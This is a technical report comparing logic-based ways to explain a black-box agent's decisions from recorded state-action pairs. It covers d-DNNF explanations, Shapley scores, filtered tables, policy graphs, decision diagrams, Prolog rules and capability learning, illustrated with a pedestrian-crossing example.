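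| Solver proposes fixing | Enough? | Explanation found | Later proposals must |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, p, r | yes | abductive {p, r} | leave out p or r |
| c, p | yes | abductive {c} | leave out c |
| p | no | contrastive {c, r} | include c or r |
| r | no | contrastive {c, p} | include c or p |

No set meets all four requirements, so the list is complete.

Huang and colleagues prove that finding one explanation of either kind takes polynomial time on a d-DNNF. Listing explanations takes one call to an NP oracle (here, the SAT solver) for each one, plus polynomial-time work. SAT calls can be slow in the worst case, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

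In their tests, neither problem was serious. They trained decision trees on 11 datasets and converted them to d-DNNF. Listing all the explanations of one decision took at most 0.193 seconds. *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to 19 datasets with 6 to 334 variables. The average number of explanations per decision ranged from 4 to 22 across datasets, and the slowest listing took 0.914 seconds. With sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), a restricted kind of d-DNNF, the slowest took 0.142 seconds.

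The experiments also included Anchor, a popular tool that finds explanations by sampling and can't guarantee they are correct. Its average time per dataset ranged from 0.41 to 57.72 seconds. The longest was for the dataset with 334 variables, where the d-DNNF took 0.003 seconds.

Those times exclude compilation, which was easy here because a decision tree converts directly to d-DNNF. The graphs were also small, with at most 427 nodes in the 2022 tests. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) warns that compiling a classifier into a standard form can take exponential space, and often does in practice. The list of distinct rows in an agent's record avoids that problem because it is already a d-DNNF, but it may be thousands of times larger than the graphs in these tests.

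### Reasons that rest on missing rows

{No car} is an abductive explanation only because nobody recorded an empty crossing. The open encoding allows either action there, so people walk in only four of the six models with no car. Adding the pedestrian restores the guarantee:

| State 011, people walk | Observed-only encoding | Open encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | {no car}, {pedestrian, rain} | {no car, pedestrian}, {pedestrian, rain} |
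| Contrastive explanations | {c, p}, {c, r} | {p}, {c, r} |

The open encoding's {p} refers to an empty crossing in the rain. Cars might go there, but nobody has observed that case. Each encoding is therefore better for one type of explanation. With the observed-only encoding, every contrastive explanation leads to a decision the agent actually made. With the open encoding, abductive explanations hold whatever the agent does in unseen states, provided its policy is deterministic and the record includes all of its inputs.

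A tool can warn users about gaps without building the open formula. If an explanation fixes j of the n variables, it covers 2ⁿ⁻ʲ possible states. {Pedestrian, rain} covers two states, both on record, while {no car} covers four, of which only two are on record. The tool could display "2 of 2" beside the first explanation and "2 of 4" beside the second. Both this check and the comparison of the two encodings were derived for this report.

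Neither encoding is satisfactory for large problems. Agent 7 in the traffic-light study had 56 variables and at most about 54,000 recorded decisions. An explanation that left 16 variables free would cover 65,536 states, more than the whole record. Under the open encoding, every abductive explanation would therefore have to list at least 41 of the 56 facts, which is too many to explain much.

The observed-only encoding makes explanations too easy to find. If the coin-tossing controller's 10,000 different states were drawn at random from 30 yes-or-no variables, the deletion procedure would find a reason for every toss. Any 14 facts about one of these states would match only 0.6 other rows on average, so they would pass the test about 74% of the time.

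Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, study explanations based on a sample of a classifier's decisions, which correspond to the explanations from the observed-only encoding. They prove that a program can find one such explanation from a plain list of m rows and n variables in time proportional to mn². For 10,000 rows and 30 variables, that is about nine million steps, so a user who only wants single explanations may not need to compile the record.

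They also show, with an example about animals, that such explanations can contradict each other. A mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle is not a mammal, because it lays eggs. Both reasons fit a sample of ordinary animals, but a platypus feeds its young milk and lays eggs. The same problem arises at the crossing, where "no car" explains why people walk in 011 and "no pedestrian" explains why cars go in 100. An empty crossing meets both conditions, so at least one of these explanations must be wrong about the controller. A tool could search for such contradictions and suggest testing the states where they occur next.

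*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise defines both kinds of explanation over a sample, for use when a model's workings are unavailable.

### States that cannot occur

Some rows are missing because the situations they describe never arise while the agent is running. If the crossing's controller switches on only when a driver or pedestrian is waiting, it never runs when the crossing is empty. "No car" is then a good reason to let people walk, because it implies that a pedestrian is there.

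Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, show how to build this knowledge into the formula. Let φ be the condition for a decision and κ the constraint that possible states satisfy. They look for abductive explanations of κ → φ, which is true in every impossible state. The more obvious choice, κ ∧ φ, is false in those states and can make explanations longer. For people walking at the crossing, κ is c ∨ p and φ is p ∧ (¬c ∨ r). The implication gives the explanation {no car}, while the conjunction gives {no car, pedestrian}.

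In one of their examples, a company shortlists students by the courses they took. One student took artificial intelligence and probability but not logic, and the reason for the classifier's decision lists all three facts. Probability is a prerequisite for artificial intelligence, so they shorten the reason to "took artificial intelligence but not logic". *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) suggests a similar approach, in which impossible inputs get a "don't care" class.

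The observed-only encoding treats every unseen state as impossible, which is usually far too strong an assumption. A better formula for explanations would be the open encoding plus clauses that rule out states that can't occur, such as a nearest car that is both near and far. Someone who knows the road has to supply those clauses, because the record alone doesn't show whether an unseen state is impossible or just hasn't been observed yet.

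One-hot distance variables cause a further difficulty because the deletion procedure treats "far" and "neither near nor middle" as different explanations, although they mean the same thing. Huang and colleagues' explanations also use the one-hot variables instead of the original features. A program could avoid this duplication by keeping or removing all the variables for one reading together.

Constraints can also create huge numbers of redundant explanations. Suppose a traffic light has 20 cells and an extra variable, "long queue", which is true exactly when at least 10 cells are occupied. The controller gives a green light whenever the queue is long. If all 20 cells are occupied, "long queue" explains the decision, but so does any set of 10 occupied cells, which adds 184,756 explanations. Cooper and Amgoud, whose example has this structure, keep an explanation only if no broader one covers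 it, which leaves only "long queue". On a sample with m rows and n variables, their method takes time proportional to m²n², or about 90 billion steps for 10,000 rows and 30 variables.

### Other explanations a compiled form supports

Audemard and colleagues, whose frequency and monotonicity checks appeared earlier, also identify compiled forms that make certain explanations easy to find. Two of these need only decomposability:

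- **A counterfactual explanation** is the most similar state with a different, chosen action. From 011, the nearest states where cars go are 101 and 110, each two changes away.
- **A minimum-cardinality explanation** is a state with the same action that keeps as few of the original's true facts as possible and adds none. For 011, it is 010, a pedestrian waiting alone in dry weather.

The minimum-cardinality explanation doesn't mean that a waiting pedestrian always gets to walk, though it is easy to misread that way. In 110, a pedestrian is waiting and cars go. Under the open encoding, the explanation would be 000, the empty crossing, which gives the user no information.

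Audemard and colleagues proved a polynomial-time result for abductive explanations with decision-DNNF, the form that most compilers produce. Their approach relied on removing intermediate variables from the formula, which d-DNNF does not support efficiently in general. Huang and colleagues extended the result to every d-DNNF over the input variables, using only conditioning and simple checks. Intermediate variables aren't an obstacle for an agent's formula, because the program can leave them in, fix E and ¬a, and check whether any model remains.

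Finding the shortest abductive explanation is harder than finding one with no redundant facts. Huang and colleagues cite Barceló and others, who proved several versions of the shortest-explanation problem NP-hard.

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) compared types of classifier on nine queries. All nine were tractable for decision trees, and none were tractable for DNF formulas in general. An agent's record is an easy special case of DNF because it is a list of distinct full rows.

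### Shapley scores

Abductive explanations don't rank the facts by importance. SHAP scores do, using the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a group's winnings among its members. Suppose we reveal the facts of state 011 one at a time and track the probability that people walk. A fact's score is the average change when we reveal it, taken over every possible order. For a variable x among n variables:

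score(x) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (φ(S ∪ {x}) − φ(S))

The sum runs over every set S of the other variables, and φ(S) is the probability of the action given the values of the variables in S.

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) proves that SHAP scores are computable in polynomial time on any deterministic and decomposable circuit if the variables are independent. An earlier version, *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020), covered the case where all states are equally likely.

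Without either property, the problem is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the models of an arbitrary formula. The scores add up to the outcome in this state minus the average outcome, so if all states are equally likely, anyone with the scores can work out the number of models. For DNF formulas, Arenas and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can reliably approximate the scores or even tell which of two is higher.

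An agent's record fits this theorem poorly because the scores depend on what we assume about unseen states. The table gives the scores for state 011 under three assumptions:

| Fact | Cars go at an empty crossing | People walk at an empty crossing | Recorded states only |
|---|---|---|---|
| no car | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| pedestrian | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| rain | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The most important fact, by far, is the pedestrian if we assume cars go at an empty crossing, and the absence of a car if we assume people walk there. The observed-only formula is false in every unseen state, so an engineer who conditioned it on walking and ran the published algorithm would get the scores for "cars go" without having chosen that assumption.

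Using only recorded states avoids this, but the theorem no longer applies because the recorded variables aren't independent. In the record, a pedestrian is always waiting when no car is waiting.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) instead scores facts by whether sets of them are sufficient, which it checks against a sample. If we give a set the value 1 when it guarantees walking in the crossing's record and 0 otherwise, Shapley's formula gives 2/3 to "no car" and 1/6 to each of the other facts. These scores share the weakness of the abductive explanations behind them, because "no car" is sufficient only while the empty crossing is missing from the record.

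### From classifiers to agents

Almost all of this work explains classifiers. Huang and colleagues tested only classifiers, and the results of Audemard, of Gorji and Rubin, of Cooper and Amgoud, and of Arenas also concern classifiers. Nobody appears to have published abductive explanations, contrastive explanations or SHAP scores computed from a compiled record of an agent's behaviour.

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) is the closest application to agents. It finds minimal explanations for neural networks that control a system over several steps, and tests the method on two navigation benchmarks. The method uses a verifier, a program that proves properties of the network itself, so its guarantees don't depend on which states were recorded, but it needs access to the network. Explanations that span several steps also need the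 order of events, which a record of pairs lacks.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) explains agents by learning logical rules from examples. According to the paper, recent frameworks for evaluating explanations mainly cover feature scores in static, supervised learning and don't apply directly to agents.

Other recent work still focuses on classifiers. *ExplAIner* (2026) presents a query language for explaining them. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) uses the same deletion procedure as above but also seeks guarantees about a classifier's confidence, since an ordinary abductive explanation can cover both clear and borderline cases. A similar guarantee for an agent would need the agent's internal scores for each action, which a record of state-action pairs does not include.

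Agent 1 from the traffic-light study would be a good first case. The fidelity test suggested earlier, which covers all 256 of the agent's possible states, would also reveal the true explanations. Researchers could then check how many of the explanations drawn from the record were correct.

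## When is d-DNNF a better choice than the alternatives?

Of the other methods for answering questions about a black-box agent, some use the same state-action pairs, while others need the order of events, the trained network, or a way to set the agent new tasks. The simplest is a strong alternative to d-DNNF because it gives the same percentages without compilation.

### A filtered table

Under the observed-only encoding, a program can count matching rows instead of models. This is fast if we store each column as a string of bits, with one bit per row. For the crossing, with the rows in the order 100, 101, 110, 111, 010, 011, this gives:

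- pedestrian waiting: 001111
- raining: 010101
- people walk: 000111

Combining the first two strings with AND gives 000101, so two rows match. Both rows still match after adding the string for "people walk", so the likelihood that people walk when a pedestrian is waiting in the rain is 2/2, or 100%.

A computer can combine 64 rows in one operation. With 10,000 rows, a question about five facts and one action takes about 1,100 operations. If following an edge takes about as long, a compiled graph has to have roughly 1,000 edges or fewer to answer faster, compared with 330,000 for the same rows as an uncompressed d-DNNF. (These figures are rough calculations, not published timings.)

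The table can also keep visit counts, times and original sensor readings, so an analyst can move a cut-off without recompiling. Random sampling, listing models and jumping to a given model are also easy on a filtered table. *Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing* lists all three among the tasks that d-DNNF makes efficient.

The table can even reproduce the open encoding's likelihoods if we add one model per action for every possible state that wasn't recorded. This works whenever we can easily count the possible states that meet the condition.

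Compilation is more useful when the formula contains knowledge that nobody has listed row by row. Darwiche motivates compilation by the difficulty of reasoning about general propositional theories, whose models are not known in advance. For an agent, such knowledge could be a designer's rules about which sensor readings can occur together. If those rules interact in complicated ways, counting the states they allow is hard, and a table of observations doesn't help.

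Compilation could also save time on a very large record with a lot of repeated structure, if a program rather than a person asks the questions. Suppose a record has ten million distinct rows, a table query takes a millisecond, and a compiled graph answers a hundred times faster but takes an hour to build. The graph saves time overall only after about 3.6 million questions, which would take a person more than a year of nonstop work at one question every ten seconds.

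A search for minimal reasons can easily require enough tests to make compilation worthwhile. With 30 variables, finding one abductive explanation for every row takes 300 million tests. These take about 83 hours with the table, or under two hours with the graph, including compilation. The advantage disappears if the records don't compress well into a graph, and nobody has published compression figures for agents' records.

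### Short rules instead of percentages

Someone who asks "when do you let people walk?" may want a condition rather than a percentage or a list of rows. To produce one, Hayes and Shah describe the recorded states with predicates (facts that people have defined) and separate the states where the robot takes the action from those where it doesn't. They then use the Quine–McCluskey algorithm to find a minimal DNF that distinguishes the two groups, and a template to turn it into English.

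At the crossing, people walk in 010, 011 and 111. The algorithm merges states that differ in one fact, so 010 and 011 become "no car and a pedestrian", and 011 and 111 become "a pedestrian and rain". The answer is:

(¬c ∧ p) ∨ (p ∧ r)

This treats the empty crossing as a state where people don't walk. If the algorithm can treat unseen states either way, it finds the shorter formula ¬c ∨ (p ∧ r), which also covers the empty crossing.

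The two branches of the short answer about walking, "no car" and "a pedestrian and rain", are also the abductive explanations for state 011. The methods therefore complement each other, and a tool could show the short rule and use counts to report how many recorded states each branch covers.

Exact minimisation requires much more computation as features are added. Boggess and colleagues, who use the same algorithm, report that the worst-case amount of computation grows as 3ⁿ/ln n for n features, which is about 60 trillion for 30 features. They first narrow the features to those relevant to the question, which requires someone who knows the domain.

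Hayes and Shah demonstrated their system on controllers that used hand-written conditions, tables of learned values and deep neural networks, and they present it as a way to help non-experts diagnose faults. The d-DNNF method has been tried on a narrower range of controllers. The case for DNF as a format is weaker, since Booth and colleagues found that it had no significant advantage when people read explanations.

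### Adding what happens next

A policy graph can show how the crossing's controller will eventually let a waiting pedestrian across because, unlike a minimised rule or a d-DNNF, it contains the order of events. *Intention-aware policy graphs* traces this approach to Hayes and Shah and describes it as a model of both the agent and its environment. Each node is a state, described by predicates, and each edge is an action that led from one state to another. Simple counting gives the probability of each action in a state and of each state that can follow.

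Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, also store how often the agent visits each state, so their graph can give shares of visits as well. The user can then propose a "desire", which is an action and the states in which it would be desirable. The agent's "intention" in any state is the probability that it will go on to fulfil that desire. A program calculates this probability by working backwards from the states where the agent can fulfil the desire.

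Suppose the desire at the crossing is to let people walk while a pedestrian is waiting. In state 110, cars go. Suppose an ordered log shows that the next state is then 010 half the time and 110 again 40% of the time, and that observation ends in the remaining 10%. People always walk in 010, so the intention I in state 110 satisfies:

I = 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × I

This gives I = 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. The original record shows only that cars go in 110, which could suggest that the controller ignores the pedestrian.

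The researchers tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and serve soup together. They built their graphs from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each. In one state, an agent was holding a dish in front of a finished pot of soup, but its intention to serve was only 50.5%. According to the graph, it would serve by picking up the soup, moving right, moving down and delivering it. Further analysis suggested that the agent left the serving to its partner about half the time because the partner, trained to imitate people, often picked up a dish too and then got stuck holding it.

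Users set a threshold below which the tool doesn't report an intention. A low threshold explains more of the behaviour, but more of the predicted outcomes don't happen. The researchers measure both effects, so users can see the trade-off at a given threshold.

These probabilities show where the behaviour tends to lead, which is not necessarily what the agent is trying to achieve. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may have no explicit intentions. Their method also assumes that the current state is enough to predict what follows, and it can't be used to reason about a course of action that the agent never took. The agent must also visit the same states repeatedly. If nearly all of 10,000 recorded states are distinct, most estimates of what happens next rest on a single observation.

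Some evidence suggests that policy graphs capture behaviour well. The 2024 paper reports that, in earlier work, agents that used the graph to choose actions behaved comparably to the original agents. The d-DNNF method has had no similar test.

### Trees and diagrams that cover every state

A decision tree tests a series of conditions, such as whether the temperature is at most 19 degrees, and ends in an action. Engineers who use one to represent a controller usually want it to reproduce every recorded decision, so they grow it until it does. The tree also assigns actions to unseen states.

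Those actions can be arbitrary. For the crossing, the learner could ask first about the car or the pedestrian. Either question settles two states and leaves four to separate, so they score equally on entropy, a standard measure for choosing splits. Both resulting trees have three questions and match the whole record, but the tree that starts with the car predicts that people walk at an empty crossing, while the other predicts that cars go.

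Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, make such trees more compact by letting branches share parts. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Learn a decision tree and treat each of its questions as a Boolean variable.
2. Build an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) from these variables, merging identical parts.
3. Reorder the questions to make the diagram smaller.
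4. Remove impossible branches, such as one where x is above 2 but not above 0.
5. Merge parts that differ only in states outside the original data.

In tests on 25 controllers, mostly from standard verification benchmarks, the diagrams were on average (geometric mean) 77% smaller than ones that encoded each number in binary, and 16% smaller than the trees.

The second average depends heavily on one controller for a ten-room system, which needed 8,648 questions as a tree and 344 as a diagram. Without it, the average saving over trees falls to about 4%. Most diagrams were within a few percent of the tree's size, and one was 46% larger. The best results came from controllers with a lot of repeated structure. For example, a traffic controller with 16.6 million states needed 6,286 questions as a tree and 2,350 as a diagram.

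These results are relevant to d-DNNF because binary decision diagrams convert easily into it. They show that records of controllers can compress enormously, at least when the controllers come from systematic design tools and the records cover the relevant states. A general d-DNNF compiler might not compress a sparse record as much.

A predicate decision diagram is also poorly suited to computing likelihoods. The final step in building it gives unseen states whatever action makes the diagram smaller, so counting all its models would mix observed decisions with arbitrary ones. Counting only recorded states would fix this but bring back the detail that the final step removed. The diagrams are better suited to an engineer who wants to read or deploy the whole policy.

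### Rules that can run as a program

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) turns a trained network into a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. The method queries the network for its preferred action in every reachable state and builds an ordered list of rules that reproduces most of those actions. The program follows the first rule that applies. A further stage edits the rules, keeping only edits that increase the program's expected reward.

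The rules can contain variables that stand for objects or directions. For example, the rule "move in direction D if D leads to the key" covers every position in a grid, whereas a d-DNNF needs a separate Boolean variable for each direction.

The method also comes with a guarantee about how much reward the program can lose compared with the network's preferred actions:

loss ≤ 2Rε/(1 − γ)²

Here R is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. ε is the share of the network's visits to states where the program's action differs from the network's, with later visits counting for less. γ weights future rewards, as it did in the traffic-light controller's training. In the main experiment, γ was 0.99 and the actions differed on 5% of visits, so the formula allows a loss of nearly 1,000. The best possible total reward was 0.81, so the guarantee is useless there.

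A refined version weights each disagreement by the reward it gains or loses. It gave 0.073 in the program's favour, exactly the difference between the two policies. However, calculating it requires a complete model of the environment and a list of every reachable state. The test environment, a small grid with a key and a door, had 16,944 reachable states.

Garrido-Merchán also stopped some networks' training early, distilled programs from them, and then edited the programs. The edited programs reached the best possible reward in 14 of 15 runs and came very close in the other. But they agreed with the original networks on only about 71% of visits, so a user who wants to understand the network is better off reading the unedited program.

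The rules also worked in grids of new sizes. In a similar task, programs learned on an 8 × 8 grid had a median of nine rules. They scored 0.947 on a 6 × 6 grid and 0.988 on a 16 × 16 grid. Decision trees that used absolute coordinates scored zero on both, but trees that used the same relative features as the Prolog programs transferred about as well as the programs did. The choice of features therefore mattered more than the choice of logic. A d-DNNF record might benefit in the same way from variables like "the path to the key goes left", though nobody appears to have tested this.

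On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole using four continuous readings, the rule lists scored lower than both kinds of decision tree in all 15 runs, by more than 75 points on average. One version of the rules agreed with the network in about 90% of states but scored only about 210, compared with the network's 490. Small errors accumulated over time, so judging an explanation of a controller by its agreement with single decisions can be misleading.

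### Teams of agents

State-action pairs can also be hard to record for a team of robots, because each pair would need every robot's state at the same moment, while each robot may see only its own surroundings and act without a shared clock.

Boggess and colleagues instead record the order in which each robot completes its tasks. They combine these sequences into a Hasse diagram, whose arrows show which tasks must come before others. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown. To answer a "when" question, the program uses Quine–McCluskey to find the conditions for a task, and uses "may" for those whose order is unknown. For example, an answer might be that task A must be complete before robots 2 and 4 do task C, and that task B may need to be.

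In a search-and-rescue task with nine robots, the d-DNNF method's answers to "when" questions contained 9 certain and 2 uncertain features, while an adapted version of Hayes and Shah's method gave 54 features. In a warehouse with 19 tasks, the d-DNNF method gave 153 features, all uncertain. That is fewer than the older method's 267, but still far too many to be useful to a person.

In the 21-person study, these explanations had an advantage for "when" (standardised effect size 2.16), "why not" (2.96) and "what" (2.69) questions, where 0.8 usually counts as large. Participants also rated them higher on all seven measures, including understanding and trust. This is much stronger evidence of usefulness than there is for the d-DNNF tool, although each participant answered only two questions of each type per method. The comparison method explained each robot separately and then merged the answers,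 so the study doesn't show how the new method would compare with another designed for teams.

### Setting the agent new tasks

All the methods so far, apart from Garrido-Merchán's, can work from recorded behaviour. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that chooses what to observe by designing test tasks for the agent. It designs them using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of choices by sampling them, and then discards candidate models that don't fit the results. The final model lists the agent's capabilities, the conditions under which it can use each one, and the probabilities of the possible outcomes.

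They prove results about soundness (whether the model is correct), completeness (whether it leaves anything out) and convergence (whether it settles as tests accumulate), and report experiments on several black-box systems. The earlier method in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) expresses its models in concepts that the intended users already know. The paper reports that well-chosen queries reduce the data needed and that the learned models carry over to larger environments.

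This approach is clearly better than any fixed record for questions about unseen states, for the same reason that experiments support causal claims better than observation does. However, a model of capabilities describes what the agent can achieve when asked, while a record describes what it usually does. The crossing's controller doesn't accept tasks, so a tester could only put it in chosen states and watch.

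### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Unseen states | A sensible choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered table | state-action pairs | absent, but easy to flag | people want percentages or examples |
| d-DNNF | state-action pairs in Boolean form | excluded or left open | a program asks millions of questions and the record compresses well, or the formula includes complicated rules |
| Minimised DNF | state-action pairs and a few meaningful features | excluded, or used to shorten the rule | someone wants a short answer to "when?" |
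| Policy graph | ordered observations with many repeated states | absent | the question is about plans or outcomes |
| Decision tree or predicate decision diagram | a table of states and actions | given an action by the learner | engineers need to read or run the whole policy |
| Prolog rules | access to the network and, for exact guarantees, a model of the environment | covered by general rules and a default | the task involves objects and relations, or the user wants to improve the policy |
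| Hasse diagrams | the order of each robot's tasks | absent; unknown order becomes "may" | several agents act without a shared clock |
| Learning from new tasks | an agent that accepts tasks | tested where possible | the question is what the agent can do |

For most people exploring an ordinary record, the table is the best place to start. It takes little work to build, and they can compile the same rows into d-DNNF later if the table is no longer enough to answer their questions.

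A decision tree is usually a better choice than a d-DNNF when the agent's state is a handful of numbers rather than a small set of Boolean features, because the tree can choose its own thresholds. Dividing each reading into fixed bands works less well. Garrido-Merchán proves that if the boundary between two actions depends on a combination of readings and states are spread evenly, the share of states that rules built on these bands get wrong can't fall faster than 1/B, where B is the number of bands per reading. The same limit applies to a d-DNNF built on those bands. The number of cells the boundary passes through also grows as Bᵈ⁻¹ for d readings. With eight readings and ten bands each, that is on the order of ten million cells, far more than most records could cover.

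Images are harder still, because a single pixel means nothing to the user. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) starts from pixels and looks for high-level capabilities, since a list of an agent's keystrokes is too detailed to show what the agent can do. This approach suits an agent that accepts tasks.

If only recordings exist, someone has to label them with meaningful facts before any of the logical methods can work. It makes sense to label a small sample first and check it for conflicting actions, because if the labels miss something the agent uses, compiling them would only produce misleading answers faster.
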